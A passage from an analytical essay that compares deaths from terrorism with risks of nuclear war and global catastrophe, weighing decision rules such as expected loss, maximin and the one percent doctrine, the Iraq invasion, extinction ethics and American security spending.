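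The result depends on a probability that nobody knows. The expected loss from war exceeds the direct loss if t, the chance that an attack leads to nuclear war, is above 1.5 in a million. If the chance of the fighting becoming nuclear were 1 in 200,000 instead of 1 in 2,000, t would be 1 in a million and the expected loss from war would be 20 deaths, which is less than the direct loss. Five crises without a nuclear explosion are consistent with either probability.

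It is easy to misapply this formula by using the whole chance of war instead of only the part that the attack adds. Historians still argue about whether Europe would have gone to war soon after 1914 without the murders in Sarajevo. If it would have, the assassin was responsible for far fewer of the deaths than the sequence of events suggests. It is also easy to count the same war twice, because estimates of the risk of nuclear war normally include wars that begin with a terrorist attack. Anyone who adds those deaths to the terrorism total must subtract them from the nuclear total before comparing the two.

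Where an attack happens can matter more than how many people it kills. The same attack in a country with no nuclear-armed rival to blame would have a t close to zero and an expected loss of about 30, unless the government's response did great harm in some other way. Most terrorism is of this kind, so it remains a bounded threat. For the few pairs of states where t might be significant, controlling the crisis could save more lives than limiting the damage at the scene. In the invented example, doctors could save 15 people by treating half of the victims successfully, while a hotline that halved the chance of the fighting becoming nuclear would save an expected 1,000.

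## How much weight policy should give the worst case

A government can compare dangers by multiplying deaths by probability, or it can concentrate on the worst outcome it can imagine, or act against any serious danger it cannot rule out. American officials made arguments of each kind after September 2001, and these arguments sometimes lead to different priorities.

### Four rules applied to two dangers

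Suppose a country faces a 1 percent chance each year of a terrorist attack that kills 100,000 people, and a 0.01 percent chance each year of a nuclear war that kills 5 billion. These figures are invented, and for simplicity the war does not cause extinction.

The expected loss is 1,000 deaths a year from the attack and 500,000 from the war, so a government that wants to minimise expected loss would treat the war as 500 times as serious. It might find this hard to defend to voters, because over a century there is a 63 percent chance of at least one such attack but only a 1 percent chance of the war. It should not necessarily put all its effort into preventing war either, because its choice should depend on how much each measure would reduce the expected loss. Ending the risk of the attack altogether would save an expected 1,000 lives a year, as would reducing the chance of war by one part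 in 500. If the government cannot reduce the chance of war by even that much, it should work on preventing the attack.

Maximin means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If the government can eliminate only one of the two dangers, maximin favours eliminating the risk of war, because the worst that could then happen is 100,000 deaths. This would be true even if the chance of war were one in a trillion, since the rule doesn't take probability into account. Making war less likely therefore has no value under maximin if war remains possible. A hotline that halved the chance of war, for example, would leave the worst outcome at 5 billion deaths.

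Disarmament shows the opposite problem. Suppose the nuclear powers cut their arsenals so far that a war would kill 1 billion people instead of 5 billion, but the cuts weakened deterrence. Under maximin, the cuts are better however likely war becomes. Under expected loss, they are better only if the yearly chance of war, originally 0.01 percent, stays below 0.05 percent.

The precautionary principle comes mainly from environmental policy. In its weak form, it holds that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for failing to act against serious or irreversible harm. The strong form, given in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (Buchak, 2019), is that we must take serious measures to prevent any serious harm we cannot rule out. Neither the attack nor the war can be ruled out, so the government must act against both, but the principle does not help it divide its effort between them. *Beyond the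 Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) makes a more basic objection. Every course of action, including doing nothing, creates some risk, so the strong form forbids all of them.

Under the "one percent doctrine", a government treats a catastrophe with a 1 percent chance as certain. The attack then counts as 100,000 deaths, a hundred times its expected loss, while the war falls below the threshold. The result depends on the period the government considers. Over 101 years, the chance of the war also passes 1 percent, so the government would have to treat 5 billion deaths as certain.

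| Rule | Weight given to the attack | Weight given to the war | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 1,000 deaths a year | 500,000 deaths a year | The war |
| Maximin | 100,000 deaths | 5 billion deaths | The war, however unlikely |
| Strong precautionary principle | Must act | Must act | None |
| One percent doctrine, applied literally to one year | 100,000 deaths, as if certain | Below the threshold | The attack |

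### The one percent doctrine and the invasion of Iraq

The one percent doctrine takes its name from a 2006 book by the journalist Ron Suskind. In PBS NewsHour's *The One Percent Doctrine*, Suskind described a November 2001 White House briefing where CIA officials told Vice President Dick Cheney that Osama bin Laden had met Pakistani nuclear scientists shortly before the September 11 attacks. By Suskind's account, Cheney replied that if there was even a 1 percent chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaida get a bomb, the government must respond as though it were "a certainty".

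Cheney had reason to be alarmed. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron notes in the London Review of Books that one of the scientists had helped found an organisation that, according to a Libyan informant, had offered to help Libya build nuclear weapons. A 1 percent chance of losing a city justifies a large and urgent effort. But treating the chance as a certainty removes any reason to ask how large the effort should be. In The American Prospect's *Doctrinal Errors*, Suskind objected that the doctrine separated analysis from action and made suspicion enough to act on.

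No government could follow the doctrine consistently, because it would face too many such threats at once. Washington Monthly's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) pointed out that the Bush administration had not reacted to every 1 percent threat this way. It must have had some other basis for choosing which ones to act on.

The Bush administration's most important choice was to invade Iraq. President Bush argued in October 2002 that the United States could not wait for final proof of Iraq's weapons, because that proof might come "in the form of a mushroom cloud". George Tenet, the CIA's director at the time, said in an interview published by Michigan Public (2007) that the agency had believed Iraq was restarting its nuclear programme but would not have a weapon until 2007 or 2009.

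*Precaution Against Terrorism* (Stern and Wiener, 2006) argues that the 2003 invasion of Iraq was the precautionary principle applied to war. The American and British governments said that Saddam Hussein, its ruler, had to prove he had no weapons of mass destruction. It is hard to see how he could have, since handing over some weapons would have suggested that he was hiding others, and a denial would have looked like stonewalling. United Nations inspectors found nothing, but this did not convince American intelligence agencies. After the invasion, American investigators concluded that Iraq had essentially destroyed its weapons capacity soon after the 1991 Gulf War and had closed its last biological weapons plant by 1996.

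Earlier failures to detect threats contributed to this mistake. Western analysts had underestimated several countries' weapons programmes, including Iraq's before 1991, and American agencies had failed to stop the September 11 attacks. They were determined not to miss another threat. But a government that acts on weaker evidence to avoid missing real threats will also act on more false ones, which can mean fighting a deadly war over a threat that does not exist.

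Stern and Wiener use an example to show how much the one percent doctrine can distort a decision. A 1 percent yearly chance of an attack that kills 500,000 people has an expected loss of 5,000 deaths a year. They accept that this could justify a war if the war were cheap and created few new risks. Under the doctrine, however, the attack counts as 500,000 deaths, and almost any war that might prevent it seems worthwhile.

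Estimating costs and benefits in advance does not guarantee a good decision either. Before the invasion, economists led by Steven Davis calculated that war would bring large net benefits compared with containing Iraq. They expected the war to cause about 35,000 deaths over roughly 30 years. According to a later study by Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec, about 32,000 people died in the first two to three years. Wallsten and Kosec also estimated that the invasion had prevented about 24,000 killings by Saddam's government, assuming he would have kept killing at the rate Davis's group had estimated from earlier decades. Neither study counted the chance that the war would lead to more terrorism.

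Iraq is an imperfect test of the one percent doctrine. Waldron observes that very few people who thought Iraq might have such weapons would have put the chance as low as 1 percent, and that some might have said one in three or one in five. It was much less likely that Iraq would use a nuclear weapon against the United States or give one to terrorists, which Lieber and Press later argued would make little sense for any state.

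Officials also had other motives. Common Dreams' *After Thousands Have Died, Tenet Comes Clean* (2007) quotes Tenet's memoir, in which he doubted that weapons of mass destruction were the principal cause of the war. According to The Nation's *George Tenet's Evasions*, he also wrote that the administration never seriously considered alternatives to a full-scale war or what would follow it. If Tenet was right, fear of the worst case mattered more for winning support for the war than for the decision to fight it.

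### Neglected probabilities, costs and side effects

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein blames much of the public's support for extreme precautions on what he calls probability neglect. He argues in *Probability Neglect* (2002) that people feeling strong emotions concentrate on how bad an outcome would be and think too little about how likely it is. In an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, people would typically pay $7 to avoid a 1 percent chance of a painful electric shock, and only $10 to avoid a 99 percent chance. Sunstein argued a year later, in *Terrorism and Probability Neglect*, that terrorists exploit this tendency to create fear out of proportion to the danger.

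Waldron describes one result of the one percent doctrine. American authorities sent soldiers to New York's Grand Central Station several times in 2003 because they suspected that al-Qaida was hiding the coordinates of targets, including the station, inside ordinary digital images. There turned out to be almost nothing behind the suspicion. Waldron also points out that the doctrine could justify torture. Anyone who would torture a prisoner known to have hidden a nuclear bomb would, under the doctrine, also have to torture one who had a 1 percent chance of having done so.

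People can also make the opposite mistake. Sunstein worries in *Worst-Case Scenarios*, an article for *The New Republic*, that people neglect unlikely disasters until something reminds them that they happen. Few people alive can remember a nuclear attack, while hundreds of millions watched the World Trade Center fall. This could lead the public to worry too little about nuclear war and too much about terrorism, even if it would judge both sensibly with better information. Sunstein recommends considering both the size of a disaster and its probability. City Journal quotes his example that a 1 percent chance of 10,000 deaths deserves no less attention than a 50 percent chance of 200. Both have an expected loss of 100 deaths.

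Schneier (2010), in *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe*, objects mainly that worst-case thinking ignores the costs of acting, so it can support any policy or its opposite. For example, if the United States did not invade Iraq, Saddam Hussein might use nuclear weapons he might have, but an invasion might lead to widespread violence in the Middle East. Someone who considers only one of these dangers will think the choice is obvious. Schneier also objects that worst-case thinking rewards ignorance, because the less people know about a threat, the more they can imagine.

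Stern and Wiener's remedy is to list all the important consequences of a policy before adopting it. In their framework, an action is worth taking when

**T + A > C + R**

T is the reduction in the risk the policy targets, A is any other benefit, C is the cost, and R is the increase in other risks, called countervailing risks. In Iraq, T was reducing the threat from weapons of mass destruction, and A might have included freeing Iraqis from a dictatorship. The countervailing risks included civilian deaths, more recruits for terrorist groups, and less American attention to Iran and North Korea. A false alarm might also make allies ignore the next warning, even if it was true.

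Some of these risks would have been greater if Iraq had possessed the weapons. An invasion gives a government a reason to use its weapons before losing them, and terrorists might steal or buy them in the chaos. After the invasion, Iraqi authorities reported that thieves had taken 380 tons of high explosives from a site the International Atomic Energy Agency had sealed. Under this framework, policymakers therefore consider the risks of a response as well as whether the threat is real. Even a real threat may not justify a war, though a less drastic response may be justified when the threat is uncertain.

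Stern and Wiener wanted a White House office to review major counterterrorism measures in this way, as another office already reviewed health and environmental regulations. They argued that reviews need not delay the response to an imminent attack, because analysts could prepare for likely scenarios in advance. They added that the months of diplomacy before the Iraq war had left plenty of time for a review.

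Adding up a policy's consequences doesn't show who suffers them. Waldron mainly criticizes Sunstein for paying too little attention to how burdens are distributed. Most of the people who died in the Iraq war were Iraqis, who had never agreed to bear that risk for the safety of Americans. A policy could be unjust even if it reduced total expected deaths.

### When extra weight for catastrophe is reasonable

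The best argument for giving extra weight to the worst case is that governments often do not know the probability of a catastrophe. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they cannot. Without a probability, governments cannot calculate an expected loss. The philosopher John Rawls thought that maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome, could then be sensible if the person choosing cares very little about what they might gain by taking the chance, and if the other options have outcomes they could hardly accept.

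*Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) discusses an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. With option A, you either receive $100 or get shot. With option B, you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea how likely each result is, it makes sense to give up the chance of an extra $50 to avoid being shot. Gardiner adds that the danger must be realistic, since people can imagine a disaster following from almost anything.

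Real decisions are rarely so easy, because preventing a catastrophe usually costs a lot. Sunstein imagines a society facing up to 1,000 possible catastrophes of unknown probability. If it spent heavily on preventing each one, it could soon run out of money for less severe but far more likely disasters. In *Maximin* (2020) he had called the maximin rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, though he allowed exceptions. He thinks it makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, the possible gains are similar, and avoiding the worst case doesn't require giving up a great deal.

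Pure uncertainty is also unusual. A government may not know the exact probability of a disaster but still be confident that it lies within a certain range. For such cases, Sunstein suggests break-even analysis, which means working out how likely the disaster would have to be to change the decision. In the invented pair, the war has a larger expected loss than the attack if its yearly chance is more than 1 in 5 million. The superforecasters' estimate of the chance that nuclear weapons cause extinction by 2100 is equivalent to about 1 in 100,000 a year. That is about 50 times the break-even point, even though extinction is worse than the invented war. The war would still have the larger expected loss if the estimate were far too high.

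Buchak offers a reason for caution that applies even when probabilities are known. In ordinary expected value, a loss with probability p has a weight of p. Buchak argues that a rational person may give bad outcomes more weight than this. In one version, where the good outcome's weight is the square of its probability, the bad outcome's weight is

**1 − (1 − p)²**

For a small p, this is almost exactly 2p. The attack counts as 1,990 deaths a year instead of 1,000, and the war as about 1 million instead of 500,000. Both dangers get about twice as much weight relative to a certain benefit, such as a road that would save a known number of lives. Their ranking does not change, and neither is treated as close to certain.

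Writing about climate change, Buchak adds an ethical argument for using cautious weights when a decision affects other people. If we do not know how willing those people are to take risks, we should not expose them to a risk that some reasonable people would refuse. A similar argument seems to apply to nuclear policy, which affects billions of people who have no vote in a nuclear-armed country. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) defends this kind of risk-avoidance as a better basis for precaution than unknown probabilities. But the same caution applies to the side effects of a precaution. A government that gives extra weight to the worst outcome of leaving a dictator in power must do the same for the worst outcome of removing him.

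### Whether extinction is worse than its death toll

So far each death has counted equally, whether or not it was among the last. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare three outcomes:

1. Peace.
2. A nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's population.
3. A nuclear war that kills everyone.

Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. The death tolls support that view, since at today's population the first war would kill about 8 billion people and the second only about 80 million more. Parfit believed the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because survivors of the first could rebuild. The Earth may remain habitable for another billion years,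 and civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so extinction could prevent nearly all of human history.

Nick Bostrom argues in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) that on many theories of value, even a small reduction in existential risk has enormous expected value. If a billion people are alive at any time and each lives for 100 years, there will be 10^16 lives, or 10 million billion, over a billion years. Reducing the risk of losing them by one millionth of one percentage point is then worth 100 million lives in expectation. Bostrom proposed a rule, "maxipok", of maximising the probability of an acceptable outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe.

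This would greatly change the worked example. Suppose the war that kills 5 billion people also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to extinction. The yearly chance of extinction is then 1 in 10 million, and the expected loss is a billion future lives a year, 2,000 times the 500,000 expected deaths among people now alive.

Many people doubt that future lives should count in this way. If humanity died out, the people who would have lived later would never exist, so it is hard to say who would be worse off. Parfit spent decades arguing against the principle that an act can be wrong only if it is worse for someone. A government that chooses a cheap but polluting policy changes how people live and whom they meet, and eventually who is born. The people who later suffer from the pollution would not otherwise have existed, so the policy is not worse for them. Parfit argued in a lecture that such harm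 is nevertheless just as bad, and he was still working on the problem in *Future people, the non-identity problem, and person-affecting principles* (2017).

That argument shows that we can wrong people whose existence depends on our choices, but not that we have a duty to ensure that future people exist. Someone can consistently care about any people who live in 2200 without thinking that people who never exist lose anything.

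Adding up lives also has implications that many people reject. *Parfit's Puzzle* (Kitcher 2000) describes a world of ten billion people with excellent lives. If value is just the sum of whatever makes each life worth living, a sufficiently larger population whose lives were barely worth living would be better. Parfit called this the "Repugnant Conclusion" and tried to avoid it. People who reject it can still think extinction is especially bad, perhaps because it would end projects that many generations have worked on, but they need a different argument from Bostrom's.

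These doubts don't much affect the comparison between nuclear war and terrorism. If we count only the 8 billion people now alive, the superforecasters' estimate of the risk of extinction from nuclear war implies about 6 million expected deaths by 2100, or roughly 76,000 a year. That annual toll is more than ten times the number of people terrorists killed in 2025, and it excludes deaths in nuclear wars that don't cause extinction.

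### Tiny chances of enormous losses

Bostrom's figures create a different problem, which also affects terrorism. Suppose the invented attack has a one in a billion chance of leading to human extinction, perhaps through a long chain of wars. With 10^16 future lives at stake, the expected loss from that possibility is 100,000 lives a year, a hundred times the expected loss from the attack itself. Nobody could know whether the chance was one in a billion, one in a trillion or zero, yet this guess would largely determine policy.

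If a decision rule has no limit on how much an outcome can matter, a bad enough outcome will outweigh everything else, however improbable it is. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. One way to avoid it is to ignore any risk with a probability below some threshold, such as one in a million or less. But 10,000 independent risks of one in a million add up to about a 1 percent chance that at least one of them occurs, and a government that applied the threshold to each risk separately would ignore all of them. Another way is to cap how much any outcome can count, but the government would then be almost indifferent between a disaster near the cap and one far worse.

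Estimates of what is at stake may also be much too high. Thorstad argues in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that writers on existential risk have inflated the value of reducing it. One problem is that preventing extinction this century does not secure the next billion years. If humanity faces a 1 percent chance of extinction every century, it will last about 100 more centuries on average. With a billion people alive at a time, that means 100 billion future lives rather than 10^16. The yearly expected loss of future lives in the worked example then falls from a billion to 10,000, far below the 500,000 deaths among living people. Bostrom's conclusion therefore depends on the risk of extinction eventually becoming very small and staying that way.

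### Terrorism and extinction compared

Several objections to worst-case reasoning about terrorism also apply to reasoning about extinction, though the critics who raised them were mostly not writing about it. Schneier, for example, complains that a worst case can support opposite policies. Large nuclear arsenals might cause extinction, but giving them up might make a catastrophic war more likely. Someone who imagines only one of these disasters can easily justify doing anything to prevent it.

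Stern and Wiener's objection may be even more important here, because a larger catastrophe can be used to justify more harmful precautions. If reducing the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point is worth 100 million lives, a government could justify a war to achieve that reduction even if it expected the war to kill 50 million people. In 2002, the year of Bush's National Security Strategy, Bostrom argued that a powerful country might sometimes have to act pre-emptively, and without wide agreement, to prevent an existential disaster. A government that believed it was saving humanity would have even less reason than the Bush administration to consider what might go wrong.

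Bostrom and Cheney also treat probability differently. Bostrom multiplies the loss by the probability of extinction, so if new evidence made extinction ten times less likely, his expected loss would be ten times smaller. Cheney proposed to treat a 1 percent chance as a certainty, so under his one percent doctrine new evidence would make no difference unless it pushed the chance below 1 percent.

The evidence that a nuclear catastrophe could happen is also stronger than the evidence against Iraq was. Thousands of warheads exist, governments have plans for using them, and the typical expert or superforecaster puts the chance of a war that kills millions at 1 percent or more. The argument for preventing nuclear war therefore does not depend on a tiny probability, although an argument based only on extinction might.

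Governments can also learn from terrorist attacks, as they did when they reinforced cockpit doors after 2001, but nobody would be left to learn from extinction. People will never find a human extinction in the historical record, however high the risk has been, so governments can't wait for a clear example before acting. This is a good reason to act on weaker evidence than usual, but not to ignore the drawbacks of acting.

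Keeping hotlines open and protecting warning systems against false alarms would be worthwhile over a wide range of risk estimates, because countries give up very little by doing so. For the same reason, these precautions come close to meeting Rawls's conditions for basing a decision on the worst case. Screening orders for synthetic DNA has similar advantages as a defence against engineered disease. Invading a country does not, because an invasion is certain to kill people, while the deaths it is meant to prevent might never have happened.

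## What the scale of harm implies for security spending

A government can keep a hotline open at little cost, but airport screening, police intelligence and vaccine stockpiles cost billions of dollars a year and compete for the same money. Mueller, a political scientist, and Stewart, an engineer, argue that the United States spends far too much on counterterrorism. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that the country spends far too little on preventing global catastrophes. Both pairs use ordinary cost-benefit analysis rather than a special rule for worst cases.

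### The yearly risk of death from terrorism

Mueller and Stewart, in *Terrorism and Bathtubs* (2018), divided each country's average yearly deaths from terrorism by its population.

| Place and period | Yearly risk of death |
|---|---|
| Northern Ireland, 1970–2015 | 1 in 52,000 |
| United Kingdom, 1970–2016 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| Western Europe, 1970–2016 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| United States, 1970–2016 | 1 in 4 million |
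| Canada, 1970–2016 | 1 in 4.4 million |
| Australia, 1970–2016 | 1 in 8 million |
| United States, 2002–2016 | 1 in 39 million |

For comparison, an American's yearly risk was about 1 in 9,500 from traffic accidents and 1 in 725,000 from drowning in a bathtub. Single attacks account for much of the terrorism risk in several countries. Most of the Canadian deaths came from the Air India bombing, and most of the Australian ones from bombings in Bali.

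Mueller and Stewart judged whether such risks are acceptable by looking at how regulators treat other dangers. They found that regulators usually call a yearly risk of death unacceptable if it is above 1 in 10,000, or perhaps 1 in 100,000, and acceptable if it is below 1 in 1 million or 1 in 2 million. Risks in between are tolerable, and worth reducing if doing so costs fairly little. British and Japanese nuclear regulators, for example, set a limit of 1 in 1 million for the public. By these standards, terrorism is an acceptable risk in most rich countries. American deaths from terrorism would have to rise about 35-fold to reach a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000, which would mean an attack like that of September 2001 at least once a year.

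The same thresholds lead to a very different conclusion for nuclear war. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament gave a 4 percent chance that nuclear weapons would kill over a tenth of humanity by 2100. Spread evenly over the period, that chance implies a yearly risk of death of at least 1 in 20,000 for the average person, about 200 times an American's long-run risk from terrorism. The forecast is far less certain than a count of past deaths, but even if it were 50 times too high, the yearly risk would still be at least 1 in 1 million.

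These thresholds are a limited guide to spending. Regulators developed many of them for dangers such as a power plant's risk to its neighbours, and the thresholds do not show how much reducing a risk would cost.

### How many attacks must a measure prevent?

Nobody knows how many attacks there would be without security measures, so Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, worked backwards from the cost. They calculated how many attacks a year would have to occur, in the absence of all security, before a measure paid for itself:

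**N = C / (L × R)**

N is the number of attacks, C is the yearly cost of the measure, L is the loss from one attack, and R is the share of the risk that the measure removes.

They applied this to the growth in American domestic counterterrorism spending after 2001, which they put at $75 billion a year. Federal agencies accounted for $50 billion of the increase, intelligence for $15 billion, and states and cities for $10 billion. They assumed that older security measures and a more alert public removed 45 percent of the risk, and that the new spending removed another 50 percent. For an attack like the London bombings of 2005, which killed 52 people, they assumed a loss of $5 billion, most of it from lost business and tourism. N is then 75 / (5 × 0.5), or 30. For the new spending to break even, there would have to be 30 such attacks a year without any security, and the spending would have to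 stop 15 of them.

The number of attacks the spending must stop is C divided by L, so it does not depend on R. If the spending removed only 10 percent of the risk, it would still have to stop 15 attacks a year, but 150 would have to occur each year without it. Changing the loss from each attack makes a much bigger difference. The table holds C at $75 billion and R at 50 percent.

| Type of attack | Loss | Attacks without any security | Attacks the spending must stop |
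|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Marathon, 2013 | $500 million | 300 a year | 150 a year |
| London, 2005 | $5 billion | 30 a year | 15 a year |
| September 2001 | $200 billion | 3 every 4 years | 1 every 2.7 years |
| Nuclear bomb at a port | $1 trillion | 1 every 7 years | 1 every 13 years |
| Nuclear bomb in Manhattan | $5 trillion | 1 every 33 years | 1 every 67 years |

It is hard to believe that the extra spending stops 15 London bombings a year. It is less clear whether it stops one nuclear bomb every 33 years, the figure in the last row, which is a yearly risk of 3 percent. Bunn's estimate of a 29 percent chance of nuclear terrorism within ten years is about 3.4 percent a year, so the spending would pay for itself if nearly all of that risk fell on Manhattan and the spending halved it. If the yearly risk were one in a thousand, the spending would be far from paying for itself.

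Mueller and Stewart (2016), in *Chasing Ghosts*, reply that anyone who fears nuclear terrorism this much should pay for tracking nuclear material and catching smugglers, not for protective measures that would do little against a bomb. That seems right, since it is hard to see how guards at office buildings could help halve the risk of a nuclear explosion.

A budget that fails this test as a whole can still have parts that pass. The FBI's counterterrorism work cost about $3 billion a year when Mueller and Stewart examined it. By their figures, it would pay for itself if it prevented 90 percent of the harm from one attack like September 11, 2001, every 60 years. The United States has suffered one such attack since 1970, so this part of the budget looks defensible if the FBI is roughly that effective.

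### The bathtub debate

In 2006, Mueller wrote in *Is There Still a Terrorist Threat?* that since September 2001, al-Qaida and similar groups had killed not many more people outside Afghanistan and Iraq than drown in American bathtubs in a single year. Critics came to call this comparison the "bathtub fallacy", and Mueller and Stewart answered five of their objections in 2018.

The journalist Jeffrey Goldberg objected that bathtubs are not "engaged in a conspiracy with other bathtubs". Terrorists plan, learn from experience and want weapons that would kill far more people. Others added that deaths from terrorism vary too much for past averages to be a good guide. Mueller and Stewart reply that most terrorists in the West are incompetent amateurs who still rely on guns and bombs, and that forecasts of nuclear attacks have not come true. They add that American tornado deaths can still be analysed,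 though they can vary twentyfold from year to year. But terrorists, unlike tornadoes, look for gaps in a defence, and no recent tornado season has been as far above the average as 2001 was for terrorism. Goldberg's objection is weak for ordinary attacks, which have not become steadily deadlier, but much stronger for engineered disease.

Terrorism might also be rare because counterterrorism works. Mueller and Stewart counted 124 Islamist plots against the United States from September 2001 to 2017, of which the authorities stopped 97. They judged most of the plotters so inept that yearly deaths might have risen only from six to 12 or 18 if the authorities had left them alone. Officials often claim there were other plots they cannot disclose, but Marc Sageman, a former intelligence officer with access to secret files, said he had seen no significant ones. Mueller and Stewart accept that security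 has discouraged attacks on aircraft and military bases, but argue that determined terrorists could easily have attacked shopping centres or trains instead.

One of their comparisons is less convincing. They note that Britain spends about half as much as the United States in proportion to its size, yet has had about the same number of deaths. But Britain has about a fifth as many people, and by their own figures its yearly risk from 2002 to 2016 was more than three times the American one. Geography and history could explain the difference, but so could Britain's lower spending. The critics are probably right that counterterrorism prevents some attacks. Mueller and Stewart, however, put total domestic spending at $115 billion a year. If each death prevented is worth $15 million, twice the usual value because people especially dread terrorism, counterterrorism would have to prevent between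 7,000 and 8,000 deaths a year to justify the whole budget.

Another objection is that terrorism frightens people who are nowhere near the attack. About a quarter of Americans have told pollsters that the September 2001 attacks permanently changed how they live, and hundreds died in road accidents because they drove instead of flying. Mueller and Stewart reply that other behaviour changed less than the polls suggest. American cinemas, for example, sold more tickets in 2002 than in 2000. They also include high estimates of indirect harm. In the London case, the 52 deaths account for only $400 million of the $5 billion loss. The critics are right that a bare count of deaths leaves out a lot, and Mueller and Stewart call the bathtub comparison only a first approximation. But their fuller calculation already allows for fear, so fear does not justify the budget.

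Critics also point out that bathtubs, unlike terrorism, are useful. Mueller and Stewart answer that governments also do little about lightning, which kills about 30 Americans a year and benefits nobody. The usefulness of bathtubs helps explain why people tolerate them, but it doesn't affect whether an airport scanner is worth buying.

The hardest objection to dismiss is that voters' fear forces governments into costly responses. Mueller and Stewart argue that leaders have more freedom than they think. After a bombing in Beirut killed 241 American servicemen in 1983, President Ronald Reagan withdrew the troops and won re-election the next year. After the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie in 1988 killed 187 Americans, the government relied on patient police work. These cases show that leaders can respond with restraint, but they do not show that leaders are likely to do so.

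If overreaction is likely, preventing an attack is worth much more. Suppose the loss from the September 2001 attacks includes the $8 trillion that Savell estimates the subsequent wars cost the United States. The extra $75 billion a year would then pay for itself by preventing one such attack every 109 years. But most of the benefit would come from avoiding the government's response rather than the attack itself. Mueller and Stewart conclude that not overreacting is the most cost-effective counterterrorism measure. It would also cost the least, but it depends on politicians showing restraint, which they may not do.

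### The case for spending more on global catastrophes

Shulman and Thornley apply cost-benefit analysis to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and disasters caused by artificial intelligence. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, a higher threshold than most. They base their risk estimate mainly on Toby Ord, who gives a 5 percent chance of full-scale nuclear war over a century, a 3 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic, and a 10 percent chance of one from AI. Together these imply about a 1.85 percent risk of a global catastrophe per decade. An average American would then have about a 1 percent chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

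They propose a set of precautions that would cost less than $400 billion over a decade, or about $1,200 per American. They think these would reduce the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation then has three steps:

1. A catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the population, so the reduction saves about 181,500 American lives on average.
2. At $7 million per life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
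3. If the benefit comes only after ten years, discounting it by 7 percent a year reduces it to $646 billion.

The benefit is about 1.6 times the cost. Shulman and Thornley consider these inputs cautious. With a reduction of 0.5 points, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3 percent discount rate, the benefit would be more than 20 times the cost. They count only American lives and do not assume that it matters whether future generations exist.

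The weakest input is the 0.1-point reduction. Shulman and Thornley defend it as a low bar, but do not show how much each measure would contribute. With their cautious values, the plan breaks even if it reduces the risk by 0.06 points, about 3 percent of the total risk they assume. If the true risk is only a tenth as large, the plan would have to remove about a third of it to break even, which would be difficult.

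That is a real possibility, because the risk estimates rest largely on judgement. AI accounts for more than half of the total estimated risk, and the superforecasters put the risk of extinction from disease far below Ord's broader figure. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) also cites Kemp and colleagues, who object to the method itself. They argue that expected values are not enough for judging catastrophic climate change, where crossing a tipping point could make the damage much worse.

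Part of Shulman and Thornley's argument holds despite these objections. About $300 billion of their roughly $320 billion in costs is for defence against biological threats, and they can justify that part from experience. One estimate put the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. If a pandemic that bad occurs about once a century, reducing its yearly chance from 1 percent to 0.8 percent is worth $32 billion a year. The pandemic measures would cost a little less than that a year. This reasoning does not depend on engineered diseases or on any forecast of extinction.

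The nuclear measures would cost at most $10 billion over the decade. With the same cautious values, they would pay for themselves if they reduced the chance of a full-scale nuclear war by about one part in 330. It is hard to know which measures would do that. Shulman and Thornley suggest, for example, that the United States stop keeping its land-based missiles ready to launch on warning of an attack, but they acknowledge that experts disagree about the likely effects of such steps.

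Some writers on existential risk would object to leaving future generations out of the analysis. Shulman and Thornley reply that the public would not accept a policy that demanded extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. They also think ordinary cost-benefit analysis would already justify funding most of the best measures.

### What governments spend now

Governments do not organise their budgets around these dangers, so any comparison of spending depends on what is counted. The table uses American figures. The broad total for counterterrorism is about a decade old, and the 2025 figures are rounded.

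| Purpose | Yearly spending | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic counterterrorism, mid-2010s | $115 billion | Federal, state and local security, and domestic intelligence |
| Transportation Security Administration, 2025 | About $11 billion | Mostly airport screening |
| Nuclear non-proliferation, 2025 | About $2.4 billion | Energy Department programmes to secure, remove and detect nuclear material, and to respond to nuclear incidents |
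| Nuclear forces, 2025–2034 | About $95 billion | Warheads, missiles, submarines, bombers and command systems |
| Pandemic and biological defence, 2025 | About $3 billion | Health Department programmes to develop and stockpile vaccines, drugs and equipment |

The counterterrorism total would be higher if it included overseas wars. A Stimson Center study that counted them put federal counterterrorism spending at $2.8 trillion between 2002 and 2017, or about $175 billion a year. The Cato Institute called this a good estimate of direct federal spending but noted that it left out state and local budgets and the economic activity lost to security rules. The pandemic figure also omits most medical research and the routine work of public health departments.

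Spending related to nuclear war is the hardest to classify. The Congressional Budget Office projected in April 2025 that U.S. nuclear forces would cost $946 billion over ten years. Someone who believes these weapons prevent war could count all of it as prevention, and would conclude that the United States already spends heavily on its largest danger. But anyone who thinks the arsenal is larger than deterrence requires would count only part of it, and might think the rest makes a war worse. Non-proliferation spending is also a poor measure, since much of it is meant to keep nuclear weapons from terrorists and additional states, not to prevent a war between states that already have them.

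Spending on airport security alone is nearly four times the listed spending on pandemic and biological defence. That looks hard to justify after a pandemic that killed over a million Americans, but the totals do not show what either programme would achieve with more money.

### The harm averted by the next dollar

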